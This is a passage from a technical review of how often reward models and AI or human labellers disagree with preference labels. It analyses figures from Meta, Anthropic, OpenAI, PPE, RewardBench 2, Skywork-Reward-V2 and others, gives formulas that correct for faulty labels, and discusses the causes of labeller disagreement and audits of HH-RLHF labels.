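| Meta, safety | 43.8 | 35.5 | 44.6 | 25.3 | 28.3 | 34.8 |
| Open Assistant | 46.2 | 46.6 | 32.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 47.2 | 56.2 | 33.2 | 65.8 | 45.3 | 24.3 |

Meta's helpfulness model did worse on Meta's own pairs than on anyone else's, although Meta's helpfulness labels made up about half of its training data. Meta's pairs must therefore be harder to judge or their labels less consistent. Both answers in a Meta pair came from versions of the same chat model, and the reward models disagreed with labellers more often when the labeller's preference was slight. In the Stanford pairs, the label records which of two comments Reddit readers voted higher, so one careless reader has little effect on the label.

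The reward model's errors still accounted for some of the 36.8 per cent disagreement. Touvron and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training labels both reduced disagreement, which was still falling when they stopped. Neither change would have helped if faulty test labels had caused all the disagreement.

SteamSHP-XL, trained largely on the Stanford pairs, disagreed with Anthropic's harmlessness labels 65.8 per cent of the time, much like the reward model that Yang and colleagues trained on labels from a small LLaMA model. SteamSHP-XL may also rate informative replies higher, even when they answer dangerous requests.

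The test procedure can also change the result a great deal. When Cui and colleagues tested SteamSHP, it disagreed with 48.4 per cent of the Stanford labels, twice the rate in the table. The two teams' results for the Open Assistant model are within about a percentage point of each other on three shared datasets, so the difference for SteamSHP probably comes from how each team formatted the model's input.

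### Reddit summaries across research groups

Several groups have tested reward models on OpenAI's labelled Reddit summaries:

| Reward model | Disagreement with labels |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 28.7% |
| Touvron and colleagues, safety | 28.3% |
| Cui and colleagues | 26.0% |
| Touvron and colleagues, helpfulness | 24.5% |
| Lee and colleagues, trained on human labels | 20.7% |

The labellers disagreed with one another on 28 per cent of pairs, so most of these reward models disagree with a labeller about as often as another labeller would.

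The 28.7 per cent disagreement rate is slightly too low, because Zhao and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training, kept the one that did best on the validation pairs, and reported its accuracy on those same pairs. The 20.7 per cent probably comes from easier pairs. Lee and colleagues tested their AI labellers only on high-confidence summary pairs, and the low rate suggests that they tested their reward model on such pairs too.

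Gao and colleagues' figure of 27 per cent for this dataset comes from Zhao and colleagues' other model, which compares two summaries directly. Gao and colleagues' figure of 21.3 per cent most likely comes from a similar model. On high-confidence pairs in the experiment that produced the 21.3 per cent, the model that compared two summaries peaked at about 78 per cent accuracy and the true reward model at about 76 per cent. True reward models therefore disagreed with labels on about 24 per cent of high-confidence pairs in that experiment and 29 per cent of ordinary pairs in Zhao and colleagues' test.

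Directly comparing the summaries reduced disagreement by about two points in both experiments. Zhao and colleagues expected this, because the human labellers also saw the summaries side by side.

### Training on human labels or AI labels

Lee and colleagues trained one set of reward models on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, then tested both against human labels. The last column repeats how often PaLM 2's own labels disagreed with people:

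| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | PaLM 2 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20.7% | 25.8% | 22.0% |
| Helpfulness | 24.0% | 32.2% | 30.9% |
| Harmlessness | 27.9% | 30.3% | 27.9% |

The reward models trained on human labels did better on every task than those trained on AI labels. Lee and colleagues consider this natural, because the training and test labels came from the same source. But the advantage didn't carry over to the language models trained with these reward models. People liked summaries from the two approaches equally and had no clear preference on helpfulness. They judged 88 per cent of replies harmless when the training used AI labels, and 76 per cent when it used human labels.

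A reward model can also agree with people more often than its training labels do. The smallest PaLM 2 model disagreed with people on 37.3 per cent of summary pairs, but a reward model trained on its labels disagreed on only 33.6 per cent. The two test sets may differ, so the gain isn't certain. It is plausible, though, because random labelling errors largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, so the reward model mostly learns the labeller's consistent preferences.

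Cui and colleagues' experiment shows more clearly what human labels contribute. They trained one reward model only on GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. For another, they added human labels from three public datasets. Neither model trained on the pairs from WebGPT, OpenAI's web-search project:

| Test labels | GPT-4 ratings only | With human labels added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 33.2% | 26.0% |
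| Stanford Reddit pairs | 31.6% | 26.3% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| WebGPT | 34.9% | 34.8% |

The added labels reduced disagreement by four to seven points on the datasets they came from, but barely reduced it on WebGPT. The reward model seems to have learned about particular labellers, topics and styles of answer rather than about good answers in general. The results for the first three datasets therefore don't predict how well it will do on a new one.

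### Correcting for faulty test labels

Even a perfect reward model would disagree with a wrong label. If we know how often the test labels are wrong, we can estimate the model's own error rate.

Suppose that every pair has a better answer, that the test label is wrong on a share q of pairs, and that the reward model's mistakes are independent of the labellers'. If the model disagrees with a share d of the labels, the two-labeller formula puts its own error rate, e, at

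e = (d − q) / (1 − 2q)

If a reward model disagrees with 25 per cent of test labels and 15 per cent of those labels are wrong, its own error rate is (0.25 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.30), or about 14 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on q:

| Observed disagreement | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 15% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 13% | 7% | 0% |
| 25% | 22% | 19% | 14% | 8% |
| 30% | 28% | 25% | 21% | 17% |
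| 37% | 36% | 34% | 31% | 28% |

If q is larger than d, the formula gives a negative error rate, which means that at least one assumption is false.

The value of q has to be estimated from other data, such as a second set of labels. OpenAI's labellers disagreed with one another on 28 per cent of summary pairs, so if they are equally skilled and make mistakes independently, each is wrong on about 17 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' reward model would then be wrong on about 18 per cent, and Meta's helpfulness model on about 12 per cent. On WebGPT, where contractors disagreed with one another 27 per cent of the time, Cui and colleagues' model would be wrong about 28 per cent of the time.

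For Anthropic's chat data, the same method gives an implausibly low error rate for the reward model. Crowd workers and researchers disagreed on 37 per cent of pairs, in a sample that may have been unrepresentative. At that rate, each group would be wrong on about 25 per cent of pairs. Meta's helpfulness model disagreed with 28.0 per cent of Anthropic's helpfulness labels, so its error rate would be 7 per cent. A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, but probably not by that much. More likely, the workers and researchers had different standards, and the reward model learned the workers'.

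### When the reward model repeats its labellers' mistakes

Reward models learn from the same kind of people who supply the test labels, so independence is a doubtful assumption. Without it, the error rate is

e = d − q + 2b

where b is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the label are both wrong. A mistake that both make doesn't appear as a disagreement, so the test can't detect it. With 25 per cent disagreement and 15 per cent faulty labels, the possible error rates range widely:

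| Share of the faulty labels that the model repeats | Model's error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| About a seventh (independent mistakes) | 14% |
| Half | 25% |
| Two thirds | 30% |
| All | 40% |

If a reward model repeats half of the labellers' mistakes, its error rate equals the observed disagreement rate. If it repeats more than half, the observed disagreement rate is lower than its error rate, and correcting with the independence formula makes the estimate worse.

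Training encourages a reward model to copy habits that many labellers share, though it can't teach the model to predict when a labeller will misread an answer. For example, a reward model trained on labels from Anthropic's crowd workers may learn their preference for answers with web addresses, whether or not the addresses work. This would raise its score on a test that used more of their labels.

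The formula can underestimate a reward model's error rate when some pairs are harder than others, even if the model and the labellers have no habit in common. Suppose the labellers and the model make no errors on the easier half of the pairs, and 30 per cent of the labels on the harder half are wrong. If the model disagrees with 25 per cent of all labels, it must disagree with half the labels on the hard pairs, so it does no better than chance there. Its true error rate across all pairs is 25 per cent, but the formula gives 14 per cent.

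### Human votes and verified answers

A benchmark with checkable answers avoids this problem, at least for the questions it covers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPE, a benchmark that has both human preference labels and checkable answers. The human preference labels come from 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons, in which 6,120 people judged answers from 20 leading models. The accuracy scores exclude ties.

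For correctness, the researchers took questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Language models wrote 32 answers to each question, and a program checked them. The researchers then paired right answers with wrong ones. They dropped questions that a model answered correctly less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the time, partly because a lucky guess can come with nonsensical reasoning.

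The best reward model in Frick and colleagues' 2024 tests, Athene-RM-70B, disagreed with voters on 33.4 per cent of pairs and chose the wrong answer on 31 per cent of the checkable ones. Its error rate was 21 per cent in mathematics and 41 per cent on the graduate-level science questions. They also tested a naive model that rewards length, which chose the wrong program on 69 per cent of coding pairs, so a reward model that learned from its labellers to favour length would do badly on this part of the benchmark.

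More recent reward models have improved on both kinds of label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a family of models on 26 million filtered pairs, using labels from people who had to look up facts and check that code worked. They compared these models with earlier ones on several benchmarks, including JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness, and RewardBench 2. The table converts their accuracies into disagreement or error rates:

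| Model | Human votes (PPE) | Checked answers (PPE) | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 (best of four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 35.8% | 35.6% | 29.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 32.3% | 32.9% | 40.2% | 35.1% |
| Skywork-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 34.7% | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion | 32.4% | 29.5% | 27.1% | 31.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 4 billion | 30.5% | 25.3% | 30.5% | 24.5% |
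| Skywork-V2, 8 billion | 29.4% | 24.9% | 26.6% | 21.8% |

Within the Skywork family, the largest model did best on every benchmark. Across families, a model that agrees more with voters can be less accurate on tests of correctness. GPT-4o matched voters more often than INF-ORM did, but made many more mistakes on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Starling-RM-34B disagreed with voters 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 40.4 per cent for Eurus-RM-7B, but it got 54.5 per cent of RewardBench 2 wrong, compared with 41.9 per cent for Eurus.

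The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model provides a rough check on the correction formula. The graduate students' fact-checks of Chatbot Arena suggested that voters are wrong on about 13 to 22 per cent of pairs. If that is right, the formula converts the model's 29.4 per cent disagreement with voters into an error rate that is also between 13 and 22 per cent. The model's measured error on PPE's checked answers was higher, at 24.9 per cent. One would expect this if the model repeats some of the voters' mistakes, but the checked questions may also just be harder.

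Disagreement with voters also depends on the topic. *DualEval* (2026) compares a proprietary reward model with a public one on 891 pairs from a chatbot arena, again without ties. The proprietary model disagreed with voters on 12.5 per cent of mathematics pairs and 26.1 per cent of coding pairs, and the public model on 29.2 and 42.7 per cent. Over all the pairs, the proprietary model disagreed on about 25 per cent and the public model on about 38 per cent. The proprietary model may judge answers better, or it may have learned from voters like these.

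### Reading a RewardBench 2 score

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model one good answer and three bad ones for most questions, and counts a success only if the good answer gets the highest score. Guessing on these questions is wrong 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent on pairs, so its error rates aren't comparable with the others in the table.

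The best model in their results, Skywork-V2 built on Llama 3.1 8B, got 15.4 per cent of factual questions wrong. If the good answer outscores each of the three bad answers independently with probability p, the model picks it with probability p³. Setting p³ to 0.846 gives a p of about 0.946, or an error rate of about 5 per cent per pair. In practice, a good answer that loses to one bad answer is more likely to lose to the others too, so the error rate per pair is somewhere between 5 and 15 per cent.

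The same model got only 3.3 per cent of safety questions wrong, but 22.4 per cent of mathematics questions and 33.7 per cent of questions that included a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. An average over such different tasks is a poor guide to the error rate on any one of them.

The reference labels also differ in quality. A program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and people checked every mathematics question. For factual questions, two language models judged each answer separately. Malik and colleagues kept the label if both gave the same verdict, and people spot-checked the labels. If both judges make the same factual error, the reference label is wrong, and a reward model that makes the same error is still marked correct.

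### Whether a lower rate makes a better reward model

Frick and colleagues tested how well a reward model's benchmark scores predict the quality of the language model it helps to train. They used nine reward models to choose training pairs for the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then collected 12,190 votes on the results. Agreement with human votes predicted the final scores better than accuracy on checked answers did. This is partly expected, because voters on the same website supplied both the benchmark labels and the final votes. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, agreement with human votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on checked answers predicted them as well as before.

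Four of the nine models trained with these reward models scored slightly lower than the model they started from, though the differences are within the margin of error.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to a range of questions, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning, where reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 per cent produced about equally good language models. Some with higher scores did worse because they had been built from a different base model than the language model being trained.

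A single score may also be unsuitable when people disagree about a reply. If half of readers love a reply and half dislike it, an ordinary reward model gives it a middling score, the same as a reply that everybody finds mediocre. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that produces a range of scores instead. A language model turns the prompt and reply into a list of numbers, and a smaller network then uses them to refine random noise, step by step, into a score. Repeating this with fresh noise gives many scores for the same reply, which can cluster around more than one value.

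Wang and colleagues compared these scores with repeated human labels and found that the scores split into separate clusters more often as people disagreed more. The spread of the scores also helped them decide which of the model's verdicts to reject as too uncertain. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure this ability, because it requires the model to pick a winner for every pair and checks each pick against a single label.

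## Why do the rates differ between tasks and between pairs?

The disagreement rate depends most clearly on how close the two answers are. Differences in taste, vague prompts and labellers who contradict themselves also contribute, but their effects are harder to measure. There is little evidence that chat labels are less reliable than summarisation labels when the pairs are equally hard.

### Clear pairs and close pairs

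When Meta collected preference pairs for its Llama 2 chat models, labellers had to pick an answer and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta tested its two reward models on each group separately. The table gives their disagreement with the labellers (all figures in per cent):

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
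|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 5.7 | 23.7 | 34.3 | 44.7 | 35.5 |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 10.1 | 26.8 | 36.2 | 45.5 | 37.2 |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 19.3 | 32.5 | 39.1 | 45.3 | 36.8 |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 35.4 | 42.5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 43.8 |

The safety model disagrees with labellers on 5.7 per cent of the clearest safety pairs and 44.7 per cent of the closest, although the model, the instructions and the labellers are the same. On the closest pairs, every combination of model and pair type agrees with labellers only slightly more often than chance. One would expect this if many labellers were guessing, because a model can't predict random choices.

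The same person chooses the better answer and rates how much better it is, so the rating reflects that person's confidence as well as how close the answers are. Somebody who misreads an answer may still call the other one significantly better. Meta also left out every safety pair where the labeller preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. Some of those labels were probably mistakes, and dropping them would have lowered the disagreement on clear safety pairs.

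The safety and helpfulness models each disagreed with about 36 per cent of the labels in their own area, but on clear pairs the safety model disagreed much less often than the helpfulness model. If all four preference-strength groups were the same size, the overall rates would be 27 per cent for safety and 34 per cent for helpfulness. The safety set therefore probably contains a larger share of close pairs, which cancels out the safety model's advantage.

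### How the mix of pairs changes the overall rate

Suppose a labeller disagrees with the reference label on 40 per cent of close pairs and 8 per cent of clear pairs. The overall disagreement rate is

share of close pairs × 40% + share of clear pairs × 8%

A labeller's disagreement rate depends partly on how many of the pairs are close. If a labeller disagrees on 40 per cent of close pairs and 8 per cent of the others, the overall rate is 16 per cent (10 + 6) when a quarter of the pairs are close. It is 32 per cent (30 + 2) when three quarters are close, even though the labeller is equally good in both cases.

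Meta's safety pairs behave in much the same way when one groups them by whether the answers were safe:

| Answers in the pair | Share of pairs | Safety model's disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 18% | 5.7% |
| Both safe | 47% | 43.1% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 40.1% |

Weighting the three rates by their shares of the pairs gives 35.3 per cent, close to the reported 35.5. If half of the pairs had contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, and the other two kinds of pair had stayed in the same proportion to each other, the same model would have disagreed with about 24 per cent of the labels.

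The mix can also change while a company is still collecting data. Meta gathered its pairs in 14 weekly batches and switched to newer versions of its chat model to write the answers as those versions became available. As the model improved, labellers rated fewer answers significantly better and more negligibly better. Meta also asked them to start with simple prompts and move to complex ones. Both changes would probably raise disagreement even if the labellers were as careful as ever.

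### When one model is much better than the other

Most datasets don't record the strength of each preference, so researchers often estimate it from the gap in performance between the two models that wrote the answers. Zheng and colleagues plotted GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench against the difference in the two models' win rates. With ties left out, disagreement fell from 30 per cent for closely matched models to almost none for the most unequal ones.

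Some of this trend is chance agreement, which is higher when one verdict dominates. When one model in a pair is better than the other, a labeller who only recognises the better model's style will agree with most verdicts, even if they miss the few questions on which that model failed.

Jha found no such trend on MultiPref. The verdicts of crowd workers and experts differed on 48.1 per cent of pairs in the most closely matched third, 50.3 per cent in the middle third and 51.4 per cent in the third with the widest gap between models. But this measure counts a tie as a verdict, which can hide the effect of closeness. When two answers are nearly equal, labellers can agree by both calling a tie. A made-up example shows how far this can go:

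| | Close pairs | Clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers who prefer the better model's answer | 20% | 60% |
| Labellers who call a tie | 60% | 30% |
| Labellers who prefer the other answer | 20% | 10% |
| Two labellers disagree, ties counted | 56% | 54% |
| Two labellers disagree, ties dropped | 50% | 24% |

With ties counted, disagreement is almost the same on both kinds of pair. With ties dropped, it halves.

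Jha's rule for turning the many split votes into single labels may have flattened the trend further. The three rates average 49.9 per cent. Resolving split votes in favour of answer A, then a tie, then answer B gives almost the same figure, 49.8 per cent, while the rule Jha describes using for the ranking gives 44.9 per cent. If the breakdown favoured answer A in this way, many of the differences it counted depend on which answer happened to be called A, which has little to do with how far apart the models are.

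The six models in MultiPref are also fairly similar, with win rates within about 20 points of one another. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 won about 64 per cent of its comparisons and LLaMA-13B about 9 per cent. Even the most unequal third of MultiPref's pairs may therefore be mostly close by MT-Bench's standards. The gap between two models is also only a rough guide to the gap between two of their answers, since a weak model sometimes gets a sum right that a strong one gets wrong.

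For these reasons, Jha's result is weak evidence against the effect of closeness. A better test would count only opposite winners within each third, or ask labellers how strongly they preferred their choice.

### Strong preferences in opposite directions

Closeness between the answers can't explain disagreements in which both sides feel strongly. Zhang and colleagues examined individual labels and found that on 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some people strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. In HelpSteer2, people score each answer separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues counted a difference of two points or more between a person's scores as a strong preference.

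The wider category of "diverging preferences" covers 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. It includes pairs on which labellers disagreed about which answer was better, unless every labeller reported either a tie or a slight preference. These shares aren't comparable with the disagreement rate between two labellers, because each pair had four labellers in MultiPref and three to five in HelpSteer2. If each of four labellers independently departs from the usual choice 10 per cent of the time, a given two of them disagree on 18 per cent of pairs, but the four are not unanimous on 34 per cent.

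To find out what people disagreed about, Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes:

| Likely cause | Example of what differs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | How each answer interprets an ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Amount of detail or number of examples | 38% | 44% |
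| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two poems in different styles | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader is expected to know | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to answer a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or claim to be unable | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
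| Two kinds of refusal | A lecture or a brief apology | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A false claim or a garbled reply | 14% | 24% |

"Errors" here means faults in the answers. Labellers may have missed a fault or cared about it to different degrees, so not all disagreements in this row involve a wrong label. The other rows can also include wrong labels, because a labeller can click carelessly on a pair whose answers also differ in length.

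Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes in the table from the answers, without interviewing the labellers, whose actual reasons may have been different. They also coded only diverging pairs. Chatbot answers often differ in length, so length may be just as common a difference on pairs where everybody agreed. The categories are also partly a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6.

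Still, the counts suggest that disagreement varies between tasks partly because different tasks require different judgements. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and disagreements over safety and kinds of refusal are common there, while the HelpSteer2 sample has no such disagreements. Labellers comparing two summaries of a Reddit post rarely have to decide whether the model should have refused or what the user meant by an ambiguous question, though they can still disagree about length and which details matter.

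AI labellers seem to pick a winner about as often when people are divided as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI labeller named a winner on 73.8 per cent of diverging MultiPref pairs and on 73.1 per cent of pairs where people agreed on a preference. Any winner it picks on a divided pair contradicts some of the people. It also consistently favoured answers that complied over refusals. When people were split between the two, it chose the answer that complied 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. Its disagreement rate will therefore depend on how many such pairs a dataset contains and on which side the human labellers took.

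### Raters who contradict themselves

Some apparent differences in taste may not last. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly identical material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where participants score chatbot replies, a person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20 per cent). One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The rate was about 55 per cent in a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM ratings, so it depends heavily on which ratings one compares.

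In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the disagreement rate was 36 per cent. Small changes in wording sometimes changed people's ratings a lot. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of people's ratings moved by more than 30 points. One person rated the harm of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The average rating was also 15 points lower for the second wording, so other people may have seen a real difference between the two requests.

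Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority harm verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, but their appendix suggests the effect was smaller. They repeatedly drew five raters at random and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. Draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, which is probably where the 18.6 per cent figure comes from.

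The majority verdicts on these prompts were also unusually easy to change. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had the same 100 people rate all 150 prompts, and deliberately took 64 per cent of the prompts from the middle of a computer-generated harm scale. On a borderline prompt, a small shift in the ratings can change the majority verdict. The raters judged single prompts instead of choosing between answers, so the result doesn't show how many preference labels would change.

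The removed raters may not have been unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. But prompts on one theme can range from mild to severe. Someone who rated a worried question about self-harm differently from a request for methods could count as inconsistent, while someone who rated every self-harm prompt 90 would count as consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

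Raters' personal traits explained little of their disagreement over harm. Li and colleagues collected demographic details and gave raters questionnaires on moral values and empathy. These traits accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 7 per cent when the researchers allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts accounted for 27 per cent. The questionnaires may have missed the values that matter most for these prompts.

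### The same qualities with different weights

Two labellers can agree on each answer's strengths and still choose different winners. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 AI labellers on 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. Each model chose a winner and compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The models judged every attribute with the answers in both orders, and Cao and colleagues kept only the judgements that stayed the same.

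The main analysis excludes two small models with severe position bias. When any two of the other 19 labellers chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9 per cent when they chose the same winner. For example, the labellers split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, but all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 with a stable view found the first more insightful.

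The labellers share many perceptions, but not all of them. The 85.9 per cent covers only the 22 per cent of comparisons on which both labellers gave a stable answer. With only one order, agreement falls to 69.5 per cent. When Cao and colleagues counted the lack of a clear answer as a separate verdict, the labellers agreed slightly less about attributes (a kappa of 0.43) than about winners (0.49). They also often disagreed about some important attributes. When two labellers had chosen different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for harmfulness.

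To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each labeller's choice of winner from its attribute judgements:

P(A chosen) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if answer A has more of an attribute, −1 if B does, and 0 if the labeller had no stable view. Each weight w is how much the attribute counts towards the choice, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The weights were stable when the researchers split one labeller's data in half, but differed considerably between labellers, even when they all used the same attribute judgements.

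They then kept each model's attribute judgements and fitted new weights to the reference labels of each dataset. Average disagreement with those labels fell from 33.5 to 28.0 per cent, which suggests that priorities account for some of the disagreement between AI labellers and reference labels. Part of the drop probably has another cause. The models had chosen winners in only one order, while the attribute judgements had to stay the same when the order was swapped, so the new weights may also have removed some position bias.

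The kind of answer preferred also varies between datasets. The wordier answer tended to win in Nectar, a dataset of AI preferences, and to lose in a set of checkable answers from PPE. A labeller that always favours detail will therefore have a lower disagreement rate on Nectar, even if it judges detail equally well in both datasets.

People showed a similar pattern in a very small test. Seven people compared 21 pairs of answers, chosen because AI labellers had disagreed about them. They agreed on 92.8 per cent of attribute comparisons but on only 57.6 per cent of judgements about which answer was better. On a question about choosing a stand mixer, they agreed about all three attributes and split evenly over the better answer. Cao and colleagues also chose the pairs partly because the differences were easy to see, which would raise agreement on attributes.

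### Chat and summarisation

Lee and colleagues' AI labeller disagreed with people six to nine percentage points less often on summaries than on chat, but the researchers had kept only high-confidence summaries. Meta's ratings give a rough idea of how much such a filter can reduce disagreement. If Meta had kept only the helpfulness pairs rated better or significantly better, its helpfulness model's disagreement would have fallen from 36.8 per cent to between 19.3 and 32.5 per cent, a drop of at least four points and possibly more than the gap between chat and summaries.

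Within one company, OpenAI, human labellers' disagreement rates barely differed between tasks. The labellers disagreed with one another on 27 or 28 per cent of pairs, whether they compared summaries, web-search answers or answers to general instructions. The three projects used different models and tie rules, so the similarity could be partly chance. Anthropic's higher rate on chat isn't comparable because it measures disagreement between crowd workers and researchers.

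Cao and colleagues provide the closest comparison for AI labellers, because the same 21 models labelled pairs from both tasks. The table shows how often five of them, and all 21 on average, disagreed with human labels on 1,000 held-out pairs per dataset:

| AI labeller | Anthropic chat | Chatbot Arena | OpenAI summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 35.8% | 36.0% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 36.6% | 34.6% | 29.5% |
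| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.5% | 38.5% | 36.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 42.1% | 36.4% | 66.3% |
| Average of all 21 | 39.8% | 39.6% | 39.7% |

The 21 models' average rates of disagreement with people are almost identical on summaries and on Anthropic's chat pairs, but individual models differ. Twelve disagreed less often on summaries, and the other nine on chat. The strongest models generally disagreed less on summaries, by nearly nine points in Kimi-K3's case.

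Weaker models may have trouble telling two short summaries apart. When two labellers chose the same winner, both gave stable judgements on only 15 per cent of attribute comparisons for summaries, compared with 33 per cent for Anthropic's chat pairs. The scoring may also contribute. Human ties were excluded, so a model that called a tie could not match the human label, and an unreadable verdict counted as wrong. That could explain why Qwen3.5-4B did worse than chance on summaries, with 66.3 per cent disagreement. With weights fitted to each dataset, its disagreement fell to 38.9 per cent, and 19 of the 21 models did better on summaries than on Anthropic's chat pairs. The average gap was about three points.

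Even this comparison doesn't match the tasks for difficulty. Cao and colleagues screened the pairs using stable verdicts from one of the 21 models, which may have removed more hard pairs from one task than from another. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would need to have the same people label both kinds of pair on the same form, then compare pairs on which those people's preferences were equally strong.

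## How many labels in public preference datasets are wrong?

Perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of chat pairs, are wrong. This estimate comes from a language model's judgments of random samples, and the model's error rate is unknown. Other estimates for HH-RLHF are 25 and 39 per cent. A published estimate for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, is 6 per cent, but it mostly measures how predictable the labels are.

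An audit looks for labels in a finished dataset that ought to be reversed. Auditors can have people label a sample again, give the job to a stronger model, or flag the pairs on which trained models contradict the recorded label. Every method uses another fallible labeller in place of the truth. Suppose an auditor marks a share c of the wrong labels as wrong, but also a share f of the right ones. If the auditor marks a share m of all labels, the true share of wrong labels is

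q = (m − f) / (c − f)

If an auditor marks 15 per cent of labels as wrong, the true share of wrong labels depends on what proportion of the wrong labels it catches and what proportion of the right ones it marks by mistake. If it catches 70 per cent of the wrong labels and mistakenly marks 10 per cent of the right ones, about 8 per cent of all labels are wrong. If those rates are 50 per cent and 2 per cent, about 27 per cent are wrong. None of the audits below measured both rates.

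### Relabelling by people

For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three people checked a filtered sample of 50 HH-RLHF pairs and found that over 40 per cent of the chosen answers were inaccurate. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to teach a model facts, but it isn't an error rate for labels, because a label is still right if the rejected answer was worse.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students relabel 720 HH-RLHF pairs and deliberately left "quality" undefined. Two students labelled each pair. The two gave the same verdict on 59 per cent of pairs and chose opposite answers on 19 per cent. On the remaining 22 per cent, one student chose an answer and the other had no preference.

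Because 20 per cent of all verdicts were "no preference", the students must have chosen opposite answers on about 28 per cent of the pairs where both picked a winner. Without a tie option, they would probably have disagreed on about 35 per cent of pairs, close to the 37 per cent disagreement rate between Anthropic's crowd workers and researchers.

Each student also scored the same answers one at a time. The scores agreed with the student's direct choice on only 60 per cent of pairs, barely above the rate at which two students agreed with each other. They reversed the choice on 12 per cent. Only about a quarter of the pairs with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other, so whether a pair looks mislabelled may depend on the format used.

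Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't compare the students' labels with Anthropic's originals, so their results can't show how many of the originals are wrong.

### Pairs that trained models contradict

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged their scores. In about 25 per cent of the training pairs, the answer labelled as rejected had the higher average score.

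Some of these contradictions must be the models' mistakes. The rate is close to the 28 or 29 per cent of HH-RLHF labels that Meta's helpfulness model contradicted in an ordinary accuracy test. The rate also depends on how the models are trained, since a model that memorised its training data would contradict no labels.

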